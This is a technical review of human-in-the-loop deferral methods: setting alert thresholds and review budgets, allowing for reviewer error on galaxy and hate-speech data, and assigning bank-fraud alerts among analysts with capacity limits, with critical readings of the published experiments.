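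The loss reduction is also misleading when the share of cases reviewed differs from the budget. With a 15% budget, reviewers of the wine predictions saw 18% of cases and removed 23.5% of the loss. Reviewing a random 18% of cases would have removed 18% of the loss on average, so the score added 5.5 percentage points, not the 8.5 implied by the 15% budget. The thesis reports the share of cases actually reviewed only for its own score, so readers can't make the same correction for entropy and margin distance.

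### Resetting the threshold in use

Once the system is running, every new prediction has a score, whether or not anyone reviews it. Claros Olivares points out that these scores form an unbiased sample of how often cases exceed the threshold, so a team can use them to bring the intervention rate back to the budget. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A team might keep the latest 10,000 scores and move η to the 500th highest each night. A threshold based on 80 validation cases would then matter only for the first few days or weeks.

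A longer window of scores reduces sampling error but responds more slowly when the mix of cases changes. Cases that arrive together also tend to resemble one another, so 10,000 scores from one afternoon contain less information than 10,000 from a month.

The score is harder to update than the threshold, because the team learns the model's loss only on the cases that reviewers saw (selective feedback). Claros Olivares recommends refitting the Gaussian process when reviews show that it underestimates the model, such as when reviewers keep finding correct answers in a region with high scores. To refit it, the team must store the past cases as well as the list of scores used to reset the threshold.

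### Regulating the alert rate in a data stream

A cap on the share of flagged cases keeps the workload steady only if the volume of predictions is steady. If reviewers can handle 200 cases a day, the budget is 5% on a day with 4,000 predictions and 2.5% on a day with 8,000. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (Bridges, Jamieson and Reed, 2017) builds this adjustment into a method for computer security, where detectors search network traffic for unusual events and analysts investigate the alerts.

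Each detector in their method has a probability model of normal traffic. The p-value of an event is the probability, under that model, of an event at least as unlikely, so a very unusual event has a p-value near zero. If the traffic really follows the model, the probability of a p-value at or below β is at most β. Among N events the expected number of alerts is therefore at most βN. To get no more than M alerts on average, the operator sets

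β = M/N.

If the volume varies, the system counts the events in each interval, r_k, and sets the p-value threshold to β_k = r/r_k, where r is the number of alerts analysts can handle per interval. When traffic doubles, the threshold halves. The same rule applies to thousands of detectors because a p-value has the same meaning for each.

Bridges and colleagues tested the rule on 337 minutes of simulated traffic that contained an attack. Two detectors for each of 1,246 internal addresses produced 1,565,596 scores, or about 4,650 a minute. With a target of at most one alert a minute, β was about 0.0002. This fixed threshold produced 0.64 alerts a minute, and the version that adjusted to the traffic produced 0.43. Two commonly used thresholds, 0.003 and 0.02, produced about 14 and 50 alerts a minute.

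The result was below the target because these detectors sort events into a limited number of categories. As with the tied patterns in Chow's example, a threshold flags either all events in a category or none, so the alert rate can change only in jumps. The rule guarantees a ceiling for such models, whereas for a smooth distribution the expected number of alerts equals the target.

The ceiling applies to the average alert rate, not to each minute. When the simulated attacker began scanning the network, the adaptive version still raised nearly 50 alerts within a minute. This helps a security team, since a strict cap would have hidden most of the attack, but the analysts need some way to handle the extra alerts.

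With the adaptive threshold, which follows the volume of traffic, 32% of alerts pointed to attack traffic, compared with 86% with the fixed threshold. Bridges and colleagues attribute this to their test, which merged attack traffic into ordinary traffic. The volume nearly doubled during attacks, so the adaptive threshold became stricter just when there was something to find. They acknowledge that a real attacker could do the same on purpose by flooding the network, and suggest a separate detector for traffic volume, which runs at a fixed rate and so cannot be weakened in this way.

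The second test used real traffic from an office of about 50 researchers. The detector fitted a bell curve to counts of small connection patterns in the network. A threshold of 0.01 on 200 events should have produced two alerts, but it produced more than 60. The traffic contained far more extreme values than the bell curve predicted. This is understandable, because the fitting procedure had excluded the most unusual 15% of the data. The rule failed to control the workload, but the excess alerts showed that the model of normal traffic was wrong.

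Resetting a threshold from recent scores would have hidden this. The share of recent cases that score at least as high as a new one is a p-value based on observed scores instead of a probability model. A threshold on that p-value brings the intervention rate back to the budget whatever has gone wrong. A team that resets its threshold should therefore keep the old one and track the share of cases that would exceed it. If that share climbs from 5% to 15% while the intervention rate stays at 5%, the incoming cases or the scores have changed, and someone should find out why.

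## Galaxy images and hate speech: when the reviewer can be wrong

Reviewers make mistakes too, often on the same cases that confuse the model, such as blurred photographs. A limited budget should therefore go to the cases where a person is likely to do better than the model. If reviewers were perfect, these would be the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong, but with fallible reviewers they may be different. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) worked out the best policy for this situation in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* and tested it on galaxy images and on tweets that might contain hate speech.

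### Comparing two expected losses

The rule for the fields of a scanned document already allowed for errors that remain after review, and the same comparison works for any prediction. Let m(x) be the model's expected loss on case x, h(x) the reviewer's, and λ the price of a review. Acting on the prediction costs m(x) and flagging it costs h(x) + λ, so flagging is cheaper when

m(x) − h(x) > λ.

The left side is the new alert score. It is the expected number of errors that a review removes, minus the expected number that the reviewer makes.

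The table applies the rule to the ten-band example, with 100 cases in each band. In the first version, reviewers get 5% of cases wrong in every band. In the second, they get 30% wrong in the top band and 5% elsewhere.

| Band | Model's errors | Net errors removed, reviewers wrong on 5% everywhere | Net errors removed, reviewers wrong on 30% of the top band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 35 | 10 |
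| 2 | 22 | 17 | 17 |
| 3 | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| 8 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| 9 | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| 10 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

A constant reviewer error rate lowers every band's score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. A budget of 20% now removes 52% of the loss instead of 62%. The change is larger further down the list, where loss reduction peaks at 65% after five bands and then falls, because from the sixth band on the reviewers make more mistakes than the model. Even if the reviewers' time costs nothing, checking all 1,000 cases leaves 50 errors, compared with 35 if they stop halfway.

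In the second version, the top band still contains the most model errors, but a review there removes a net 0.10 errors, compared with 0.17 in the second band. With a budget of 10%, reviewers should skip the top band and check the second, which removes 17 errors instead of 10. No threshold on the model's uncertainty can produce this choice, since any threshold low enough to flag the second band also flags the first. With a budget of 20%, reviewers check both bands, so their ranking doesn't matter.

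Once reviewers get more than 23% of the top band wrong, the second band should come before it in the review order. Above 32%, the third band should also come before the top one, so a team with a budget of 20% should review the second and third bands. Above 40%, the team should leave the top band to the model, even though the model performs worst there.

### How good a reviewer has to be

Reviewing a set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewers are right more often than the model on that set. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove this and check it with simulated reviewers. Their model predicts whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. It was right on 93.05% of the days that their system flagged, so reviewers had to be right more often than that to help. Reviewers with 90% accuracy lowered the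 system's accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and reviewers with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. The model's accuracy on flagged days was so high because the system flagged 44% of all days, including many that the model had probably got right. It flagged so many because it counted one missed warm day as equal to 100 reviews.

Knowing the reviewers' accuracy has only limited benefit. When Yu and colleagues set the simulated accuracy at 70% and gave the rule that figure, it flagged 36.8% of days instead of 44.0% and cut the total cost by about a fifth. But the system was still only 84.2% accurate, well below the model alone.

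A team that applies this test to all flagged cases together can miss reviews that add errors. In the ten-band example, reviewers with a 5% error rate who check everything halve the total number of errors, so the full set passes, even though reviewing the last five bands adds 15 errors. It is safer to compare the reviewers with the model on the cases just above the threshold.

The reviewers' average accuracy over all cases is a poor guide for the opposite reason. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) tests hate-speech detection with a simulated reviewer who was right on 84.3% of tweets and a classifier that was right on 88.3%. The paper reports 92.9% accuracy when the tweets were divided between them. The reviewer, though less accurate overall, still helped considerably because the two made different mistakes.

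### The best policy under a budget

For a fixed model and a budget ρ, Okati and colleagues prove that the best policy flags a case when m(x) − h(x) exceeds a threshold τ. They obtain the threshold by choosing the τ ≥ 0 that minimises

E[τρ + max(m(x) − h(x) − τ, 0)].

Raising τ slightly increases the first term in proportion to ρ and reduces the second in proportion to the share of cases still above τ. These effects balance at the minimum, where the share of flagged cases equals the budget. In the proof, τ is the Lagrange multiplier on the budget, so it is the rate at which extra capacity would reduce the loss, as C′(ρ) was for a perfect reviewer. If people do better than the model on fewer cases than the budget allows, τ is zero and the remaining capacity goes unused.

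When cases tie, the theorem needs the same fix as Chow's rule, which is to choose among them at random. In the second version of the ten-band example, a budget of 15% gives τ = 0.10, the score of every case in the top band. Flagging only scores above τ leaves a third of the budget unused, and adding a random half of the top band raises the net number of errors removed from 17 to 22. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, restate the theorem with an added assumption of continuity, apparently to rule out such ties, and define the threshold directly as a quantile of the difference in loss.

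### Training a model for the cases it will keep

So far the model has been fixed. If people are going to handle some of the cases, however, the model doesn't have to be good at those, and training it on everything wastes some of its capacity. Okati and colleagues therefore alternate between choosing the cases and fitting the model:

1. They train the model on all the cases, as if it would work alone.
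2. In each small batch of training cases, they compute the model's loss minus the human loss and sort the cases by the result.
3. They keep the share 1 − ρ with the lowest values. If the model already beats people on more cases than that, they keep all of those.
4. They adjust the model using only the cases it keeps, then repeat from the second step.

Under mild conditions, each round lowers the combined loss of the model and the people. In general, the procedure converges to a local minimum, where no small change helps but a different model might still do better. For convex losses, where every local minimum is a global one, there is also a bound on how far the result can be from the best possible, but this bound becomes very loose as the budget approaches 100%.

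One small simulation used 72 points on a curve that the model's formula cannot fit everywhere, and simulated people whose accuracy varied along the curve. A model trained on all the points had an average squared error of 0.0053 when it handled every case. Sending the right cases to people reduced the error to 0.0020, and retraining the model for the cases it kept reduced it to 0.0009. Pairing the retrained model with the old flagging policy raised the error to 0.0031, because the model had to decide cases it had not been retrained for. A team that trains a model this way should replace the model and the policy together. Cutting the review budget later carries the same risk, because some of the cases meant for people then go back to the model.

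The training data include the correct answers and what people said. A new case comes with neither, so the computer cannot calculate the difference in loss. Okati and colleagues therefore train a second network, which takes only the case as input, to imitate the choices of the best policy on the training data. Its output serves as the alert score, and they set the threshold by cross-validation, testing candidate values on data held back from training. The theorem guarantees the best result for the true difference in loss, which the second network can only approximate.

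### The two experiments

The Hatespeech dataset has 24,783 tweets, each labelled by three to five crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or neither. Okati and colleagues also drew 10,000 images at random from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies. More than 30 people had labelled each image as "early type" (a smooth galaxy without arms) or "spiral". These were among the few public datasets with several human answers per case, which the method needs to estimate human loss. The researchers used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

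The experiments used stored votes instead of live reviewers. The majority vote on a case served as its correct label. Whenever the policy flagged a test case, the computer drew one of the case's stored votes at random and used it as the reviewer's answer.

The comparison covered four other methods. One trained the model on all the data and ranked cases by the model's confidence alone, while another allowed for human error but assumed that people were equally accurate on every case. The 2021 method achieved the lowest test error on both datasets, with a budget of 80% for the tweets and 60% for the galaxies. In theory, a larger budget can never increase the loss, because the policy can leave some of it unused. The best results therefore came with budgets below 100% because the trained networks were imperfect.

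With a budget of 100%, the threshold τ is zero, so the policy flags every case where a person is predicted to do better than the model. It sent almost all the tweets to people but left some of the galaxy images to the model. Okati and colleagues infer that people were more accurate than the model on every kind of tweet, but less accurate on some kinds of galaxy. If so, an observatory should leave some images to the model even if it has enough volunteers to review them all.

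The result for tweets is weaker evidence than it looks. With a budget of 100%, the model trains only on cases where it already beats people, so it has little chance to improve on the rest. The loss measure also favours people. It is −log of the probability given to the correct label, and for people that probability is the share of votes for the label. When all three crowd workers agree, their loss is almost zero. A model that gives the same label a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.01, so the tweet goes to a person even though neither would have made an error. Unanimity is harder to reach with 30 votes, and a single dissenter raises the human loss to 0.03. This could explain part of the difference between the two datasets.

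### What later work changed

The theorem still holds, since it applies to any fixed model. The experiments used a convolutional text classifier and a 50-layer image classifier, with designs from 2014 and 2015, so we can learn little about current models from the shares of tweets and galaxies that went to people. Later researchers also found weaknesses in the training procedure and in the case for deferring galaxy images.

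Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, constructed data on which a linear classifier and a linear flagging rule can together avoid all errors. None of the earlier methods they tried, including the one from 2021, came close to finding such a pair. They proved that no efficient algorithm can find one in general, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Their exact search works on problems of moderate size. For larger ones, they propose a new training loss that does not penalize the model for failing to learn a case if it defers that case to a person who gets it right. On noisier data, where the best possible error was 7.5%, the exact search had an error of 11.2%, the new loss 17.8% and the best earlier method 21.4%. On real datasets, the new loss was only competitive with the best earlier method.

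Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, tested seven methods, including the one from 2021, on five datasets. They measured the reviewers' accuracy minus the model's accuracy on the flagged cases, and discussed the most accurate method for each dataset. On galaxies, reviewers did worse than the model when the system flagged more than about 30% of images. They did better by 6.8 percentage points with 20% flagged and by 9.6 with 10% flagged. The p-values for these gains, 0.047 and 0.036, are below the usual cutoff of 0.05 for a single test, but above the much stricter cutoff that Palomba and colleagues applied to correct for 665 tests. Human review of the hardest galaxies may therefore help a little, but the evidence is weak.

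On hate speech, reviewers were 29.5 points more accurate than the model on the flagged tweets when the system flagged 10% of them, and 1.9 points more accurate when it flagged all of them. By these figures, checking a tenth of the tweets raised overall accuracy by about 3 points (10% of 29.5), compared with 1.9 points for checking all of them. The model would then be slightly better than people on the other 90%, which contradicts the conclusion from 2021. But the 1.9 may be a misprint, because the paper gives the same number for another dataset and the p-value printed beside it is too small for an effect of that size on a test set of about 5,000 tweets.

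Pugnana and colleagues question whether a case should go entirely to the model or entirely to a person. In their example, two yes-or-no facts determine which of four groups a patient belongs to. The model knows one fact and the doctor knows the other, so each alone is right half the time. Dividing patients between them can't improve on that, but a model that asks the doctor for the missing fact is always right. The gain was smaller in a test on about 4,400 chest X-rays. When the doctor supplied only a verdict, asking worked no better than deferring to the doctor. When the model received the share of physicians who saw each of four conditions, accuracy rose by up to about 5%, with 90% of images under review. That comparison is not quite fair, because the shares combine the opinions of at least three physicians, while the deferring system received one simulated opinion. These results give a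 team with a small review budget little reason to switch from deferring to asking.

### Estimating how often reviewers are wrong

The simplest way to estimate h(x) is to have someone recheck a random sample of past reviews and count the mistakes. Yu and colleagues recommend estimating reviewer accuracy from audited decisions like these. Each band needs its own estimate, because you can't see a reversal like the one in the ten-band example in the overall error rate.

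Small audits leave a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers are wrong on 30% of the top band, an audit of 100 reviews has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the choice of which band to review first changes at an error rate of 23%. The audit would usually lead to the right choice, but 400 reviews would be much safer. Near the point where review becomes harmful, an audit needs to be far larger. Reviewers with a 5% error rate beat the model by only one point in the fifth band, and it takes about 1,900 audited reviews to bring the standard error down to half a point. A team can seldom locate that point exactly, but it doesn't need to, because the gains and losses near it are small.

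With more data, a team can train a second model to predict when the reviewer will be wrong, and flag a case if the first model is more likely to be wrong than the reviewer. Mozannar and colleagues describe this as the natural starting point, though it doesn't adapt the first model to the reviewer's strengths. The method needs cases with both the reviewer's answer and a separate correct answer, which are expensive to collect. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that research in this field has mostly ignored the cost of querying experts while the system is still learning when to defer. Until the estimates of reviewer error are good enough, the team has to spend part of the review budget on measuring the reviewers.

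If several people have answered the same case, the right estimate of a reviewer's loss is the average of their individual losses, not the loss of their average answer. Okati and colleagues prove that using the average answer underestimates the loss whenever people disagree. For example, if the correct value is 10, and half the reviewers say 8 and the other half say 12, the average answer is exactly right, but each reviewer has a squared error of 4.

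Once a system is running, the team can measure how much reviewers help by also running the model on the reviewed cases and comparing both sets of answers with the truth, as Palomba and colleagues recommend. With a budget of 20% in the ten-band example, the model is right on 138 of the 200 reviewed cases and reviewers with a 5% error rate are right on 190. Review therefore raises accuracy by 26 percentage points on those cases and by 5.2 points over all 1,000 predictions. This average can hide differences between groups of people. On chest X-rays, Palomba and colleagues found that deferring to physicians raised accuracy by up to 26 points for male patients but found no significant gain for female patients.

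If nobody has stored the model's answers for the reviewed cases, the team can compare cases just above the threshold, which people decided, with cases just below it, which the model decided. If these cases are otherwise alike, the jump in accuracy at the threshold measures the reviewers' advantage there. This method, called regression discontinuity, also requires correct answers for some unreviewed cases. The jump directly estimates τ, the expected gain from review at the threshold set by the budget. In a synthetic test by Palomba and colleagues, the jump was −36 points with 80% of cases under review and +49 points with 40%. Accuracy was highest with 50% to 60% under review, where the jump was close to zero. On real data, most of their estimates were too noisy to be useful. An exception was hate speech with 10% of tweets under review, where one of the methods showed a jump of 35 points. At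 that budget, one more review would prevent about a third of an error on average, so it was worth making if that gain justified the effort.

### When the correct answer is a majority vote

All these estimates require a correct answer for comparison. In the hate-speech data, that answer is the majority vote of the same people whose votes stand in for the reviewer's, which makes the reviewer look more accurate than they are.

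Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Their majority is right 89.6% of the time. A randomly chosen voter disagrees with the majority in only 16% of cases, because that person's vote helped form it. A fourth person or a model with the same accuracy and independent errors would disagree with the majority, and so appear wrong, in 26% of cases. An experiment that samples the reviewer from the three voters would therefore make people look 10 points more accurate than an equally accurate model. With 31 voters, this advantage almost disappears. The problem therefore affects the galaxy images, which have more than 30 votes each, much less than the tweets, which have three to five.

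Mozannar and colleagues insist that the correct label and the reviewer's answer are separate, even when both come from people. In their X-ray example, three or more radiologists agree on the label, and a radiologist outside that group acts as the reviewer. Their benchmark only partly meets this standard. Three of its datasets have separate human answers, but for hate speech and chest X-rays, the reviewer's answer is drawn at random from the same annotations whose consensus serves as the label.

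Adding voters doesn't help if they share a misunderstanding. If most crowd workers mistake a harmless dialect phrase for an insult, the majority label is wrong, and a reviewer who makes the same mistake is scored as correct. A model that classifies the phrase correctly is scored as wrong, so the system learns to send such tweets to human reviewers. An audit by people who know the dialect might reveal the problem, but a larger panel or a new reviewer from the same population would not.

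A sharper telescope image could settle some disputes about galaxies, but no equivalent exists for hate speech, so a platform must decide whose judgement defines an error. If its standard is what most of its trained moderators would say, then h(x) is the chance that one moderator disagrees with most of the others, and the platform can estimate it by giving the same tweets to several moderators. If the standard is a written policy that specialists interpret, most moderators can also be wrong, so the specialists have to label the audit sample.

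## Bank fraud alerts: unequal costs and several analysts

Fraud is rare. On Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, banks accept a fraud complaint for about one transaction in 18,000 (0.0056%), according to central bank figures in *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simulator of the system. By that measure, a bank that approved every payment would be more than 99.99% accurate but would stop no fraud. The cost of an error also varies. A missed fraud can lose the whole payment, while blocking an honest customer loses some goodwill and perhaps some business. Alerts are also reviewed by a team of analysts, who have separate daily limits and make different mistakes. A single threshold on the chance of error takes none of this into account.

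### Ranking by expected cost

Suppose blocking an honest customer costs a bank 150 euros and missing a fraud costs the amount of the payment. One payment of 2,000 euros has a 5% chance of being fraudulent, and another of 50 euros has a 30% chance. The expected cost of the large payment is 100 euros if the system passes it and 0.95 × 150 = 142.50 euros if it blocks it, so the system passes it. It also passes the small payment, because the expected cost is 15 euros for passing it and 105 for blocking it. The decision on the small payment is six times as likely to be wrong, but a perfect reviewer would save an average of 100 euros by checking the large payment and only 15 by checking the small one.

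In general, let p be the probability of fraud, L the cost of missing it and c the cost of blocking an honest customer. The system takes the cheaper action, so its expected loss is

f(x) = min(pL, (1 − p)c).

This is the right alert score for a perfect reviewer. If both errors cost 1, it becomes Murić and Minton's min(p, 1 − p). The threshold η is now an amount of money. If a review costs 20 euros, only the large payment is worth checking.

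The score is highest at p = c/(c + L), where passing and blocking a payment have the same expected cost. If a missed fraud costs 17.5 times as much as blocking a legitimate customer, that point is a 5.4% chance of fraud. Reviewing a payment with a 50% chance of fraud is worth only about half as much, because the system can block it without review and risk only blocking a legitimate customer.

The highest point also depends on the amount. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that blocking an honest customer does 50 reais of harm plus 2% of the payment. For a payment of 1,975 reais, the average in accepted fraud complaints, blocking becomes cheaper than passing once the chance of fraud exceeds 4.3%. For a payment of 100 reais, the chance has to exceed 34%. (These figures ignore money that the bank recovers later.)

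If reviewers make mistakes, the score is again the model's expected loss minus the reviewer's, both measured in money. The analysts in PixSim stop 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of payments that a scammer has persuaded the customer to make, and they wrongly refuse 3% of honest payments. These rates, which are also assumptions, imply that reviewing a suspected scam payment of 1,975 reais that would otherwise go through does more good than harm if the chance of fraud exceeds 0.25%. For a payment of 100 reais, the chance must exceed 2.8%. There may be far more payments above these levels than a team has time to check.

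A bank that doesn't know its costs may try to catch as many frauds as its staff can handle. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to reweighting the two classes. Flagging every case with a fraud probability p above η treats a missed fraud as equal to (1 − η)/η false alarms. If staff capacity sets the cutoff at 5%, a missed fraud counts as 19 false alarms. If staff cuts raise the cutoff to 10%, it counts as only 9, although fraud costs the bank as much as before.

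### Four cases and two analysts

A bank with several analysts has to decide which cases to review and who reviews each one. In this hypothetical example, two analysts, Ana and Ben, can each review one of four cases, and the model decides the rest. The table gives expected losses in euros.

| Case | Loss if the model decides | Loss if Ana decides | Loss if Ben decides | Saved by Ana | Saved by Ben |
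|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 20 | 70 | 60 |
| 3 | 70 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

If the model decides every case, the expected loss is 270 euros. A single threshold on the model's expected loss flags cases 1 and 2 for review. Assigning them to the analysts at random saves 80 euros, whoever gets which case, and lowers the expected loss to 190 euros (a 30% reduction). The best assignment also uses two reviews, but gives case 3 to Ana and case 2 to Ben. It saves 120 euros and lowers the expected loss to 150 euros (a 44% reduction).

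Case 1 has the highest alert score, but it stays with the model because neither analyst does much better. Ana is better than Ben at case 2, but she should leave it to him and take case 3, where he is little help. Filling the slots one at a time, starting with the largest saving, would instead give case 2 to Ana and leave Ben with case 4, for a total saving of only 85 euros.

When each analyst has a separate limit, the best assignment implies a price for each analyst's time, rather than the one price of a review implied by a single budget. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that when each person or model can take a fixed share of the tasks, the best policy gives each task to whoever has the highest expected accuracy minus a price for their capacity. The same approach works with values in euros. If Ana's slot costs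 40 euros and Ben's costs 20, case 2 is worth 70 − 40 = 30 euros with Ana and 60 − 20 = 40 with Ben, so it goes to Ben. Case 3 is worth 20 euros with Ana and −10 with Ben, so it goes to Ana. Cases 1 and 4 have negative values with both analysts, so they stay with the model.

### Estimating errors and assigning a batch

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, describe a method for doing this with real quantities of alerts. Most of them work at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. Their method, DeCCaF, has four steps:

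1. A classifier learns to estimate the probability that a case is fraudulent.
2. A second model learns to predict whether an analyst's decision will be correct. Its inputs are the details of the case and the identity of the analyst.
3. Both models give more weight in training to cases where an error would cost more.
4. For each batch of cases, a solver finds the assignment with the highest total estimated probability of a correct decision, subject to each analyst's limit.

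Many earlier methods needed every analyst's answer to every training case, which few banks have. DeCCaF needs only one analyst's answer per case, along with the correct answer. The second model covers the whole team, so it can use everyone's decisions to learn what makes a case difficult and still adjust for each analyst.

If each case is weighted in proportion to the cost of getting it wrong, the error rate in the weighted data equals the expected cost divided by the average cost per case, so a model that minimises weighted errors also minimises expected cost. If 10 out of 100 alerts are fraud and a wrongful rejection costs 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud, the frauds have a total weight of 10 and the honest cases have 90 × 0.057 = 5.13. Fraud then makes up 66% of the weighted data instead of 10%.

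However, the formula that Alves and colleagues give for the fourth step does not quite minimise expected cost. The weighted models estimate a weighted probability of being correct. To calculate expected cost, the solver would have to multiply the weighted probability of error by the average weight for that kind of case, which is p + (1 − p) × 0.057 in this example. This factor does not change who should handle a single case, but it matters when an analyst can take only one of two cases. It is about 0.10 for an alert with a 5% chance of fraud and 0.53 for one with a 50% chance. The same gain in weighted accuracy therefore saves about five times as much on the second alert, but the published formula gives both gains the same value. Adding the factor would be easy and might improve the results.

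Let H be the number of cases that each analyst can take from the current batch, such as one day's alerts. Each case goes to exactly one decision-maker, and each analyst receives exactly H cases, or at most H if the bank allows idle time. With only these two constraints, assigning the cases is a standard transportation problem, which linear programming can solve exactly even for large batches. Alves and colleagues used a general-purpose solver and found no significant improvement from running it for more than 60 seconds.

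The limits apply only in this last step, so the bank doesn't have to retrain the models when an analyst is on holiday. Because any alert may go to the classifier when staff are short, Alves and colleagues train it on all available alerts, unlike Okati and colleagues, who train their model only on the cases it keeps.

### The fraud experiment

The test used the Bank Account Fraud dataset, a million synthetic account applications modelled on anonymised real ones, of which about 1.1% are fraudulent. An alert model trained on the first three months of data flagged suspicious applications, with its threshold set to flag either 5% or 15% of the legitimate ones. DeCCaF then divided the alerts among nine simulated analysts and the classifier. Each of the ten received a tenth of the alerts in one set of runs, and their shares varied in the others.

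A common threshold therefore still determined which applications reached the team. At the stricter setting, the alert model caught 52% of the fraud in the later months. The reported costs exclude the other 48%, which never reached an analyst. People also decided roughly 90% of the alerts, so the experiment mainly tests who should review an alert. It provides little evidence about which alerts to review when a team has time for only a tenth of them.

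Alves and colleagues had no cost figures from a bank, so they inferred them from the alert threshold. If t is the probability of fraud at which a bank starts rejecting applications, a wrongful rejection must cost t/(1 − t) times as much as a missed fraud. They report a ratio of 0.057, although the threshold they print, 0.051, gives 0.054. They also tried ratios five times smaller and five times larger. As they point out, another alert model would have produced a different ratio for the same bank, so the range of ratios matters more than the central one.

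The simulation produced each analyst's decisions by starting with the correct answer and reversing it with a probability that depended on the application's details and the alert model's score. Each analyst responded to a different set of details. With the middle cost ratio and the stricter alert threshold, the analysts wrongly rejected about 28% of the honest applications they saw and missed about 17% of the fraud. The simulated history contained about 2,900 decisions per analyst.

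The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud costs 1. "One-vs-all" is a method from 2023 that trains a separate model for each analyst. It assigns each case to the analyst with the highest score, or to the next highest if that analyst can't take more cases.

| Honest applications flagged | Cost of a wrongful rejection | Reject all alerts | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
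|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in every row, though its lead in the top row is too small to mean much. Its average cost was between 1% and 19% lower than that of random assignment. If a missed fraud costs 1,000 euros and a wrongful rejection costs 57, random assignment at the stricter alert setting would cost 4,000 euros per 100 alerts and DeCCaF 3,400, a saving of 6 euros per alert. Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%.

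Each row covers 25 variations. DeCCaF beat one-vs-all in 52% of them in the top row and in 76% to 100% in the others. The paper treats wins in at least 68% of variations as statistically significant. This overstates the evidence, because the variations are not independent tests. They combine five training samples with five sets of capacity limits, and all of them use the same team of analysts.

When wrongful rejections had the lowest cost, the model of the analysts was worse than chance at ranking how likely they were to be correct. DeCCaF's total cost was still 15% lower than that of random assignment at the looser alert setting. Alves and colleagues explain that an assignment method can also reduce costs by giving the right cases to the classifier. A lower total cost therefore doesn't prove that a system has learned which analysts are better at which cases.

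### What simulated analysts cannot show

Part of the benefit of human review comes from how the simulation was set up. Alves and colleagues required each analyst's average cost to be at most 70% of the cost of rejecting every alert. In four of the six rows, the classifier's cost on the test data was above that limit, so the design largely guaranteed that analysts would do better. Even random assignment beat the classifier in every row. A bank therefore can't use these figures to judge whether its own analysts are better than its model.

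The errors are also unusually easy to learn because they follow a formula based on details available to the assignment model. A real analyst might phone the customer, notice a forged document or remember a similar case from last week. If mistakes depend mostly on things the bank doesn't record, DeCCaF will have less to learn from. The simulation also counts every case as one slot, however long it would take in practice, and its analysts never tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) adds fatigue, but its reviewers are simulated too.

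The dataset also records whether each application was fraudulent, whereas a real bank may never learn whether an applicant it rejected was honest. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) points out that fraud labels also arrive late, and that past decisions affect which outcomes a bank observes. An analyst who rejects too many honest customers might look accurate in the bank's records.

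Assignment would also distort comparisons between analysts. If the best analyst gets the hardest cases, her error rate may rise above that of a less skilled colleague. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly selected cases. This would allow a fair comparison and provide new data for retraining, but some of those reviews could have prevented more loss elsewhere.

### Later work on individual limits

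Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, tested workload limits with stored labels from real annotators. On a set of tissue images, three annotators had accuracies of 91%, 87% and 99%, and the classifier handled about a quarter of the images. Without individual limits, the system sent 46% of all images to the most accurate annotator and reached an accuracy of 97.42%. Equal workloads lowered this to 96.35%. The error rate rose from 2.58% to 3.65%, an increase of about 40%, though Nguyen and colleagues consider the difference small. When they left out the best annotator and gave the classifier about half of the images, equal workloads lowered accuracy much less, from 90.13% to 89.69%.

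On a microscopy dataset with eight annotators of similar skill, equal workloads gave better results. Without workload limits, the system assigned more images to whoever had done best on the training images, but that advantage didn't carry over to new ones. A bank should therefore check whether an analyst who seems better also does better on new cases before giving that person more work.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to control workloads indirectly, by penalizing missed workload targets during training. They wanted the classifier to handle 20% of the cases on a standard image dataset. It handled none of the cases with a penalty weight of 1 and all of them with a weight of 50. Searching between these values didn't work either. Setting the limits directly avoided the problem.

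*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes that DeCCaF relies on error estimates made in advance from past decisions. Wu and colleagues' method instead learns what each person or model is good at while the system is running. It assigns each case as it arrives and keeps a running count for each person or model. When one gets more than its share, the method penalizes assigning it further cases until the balance is restored.

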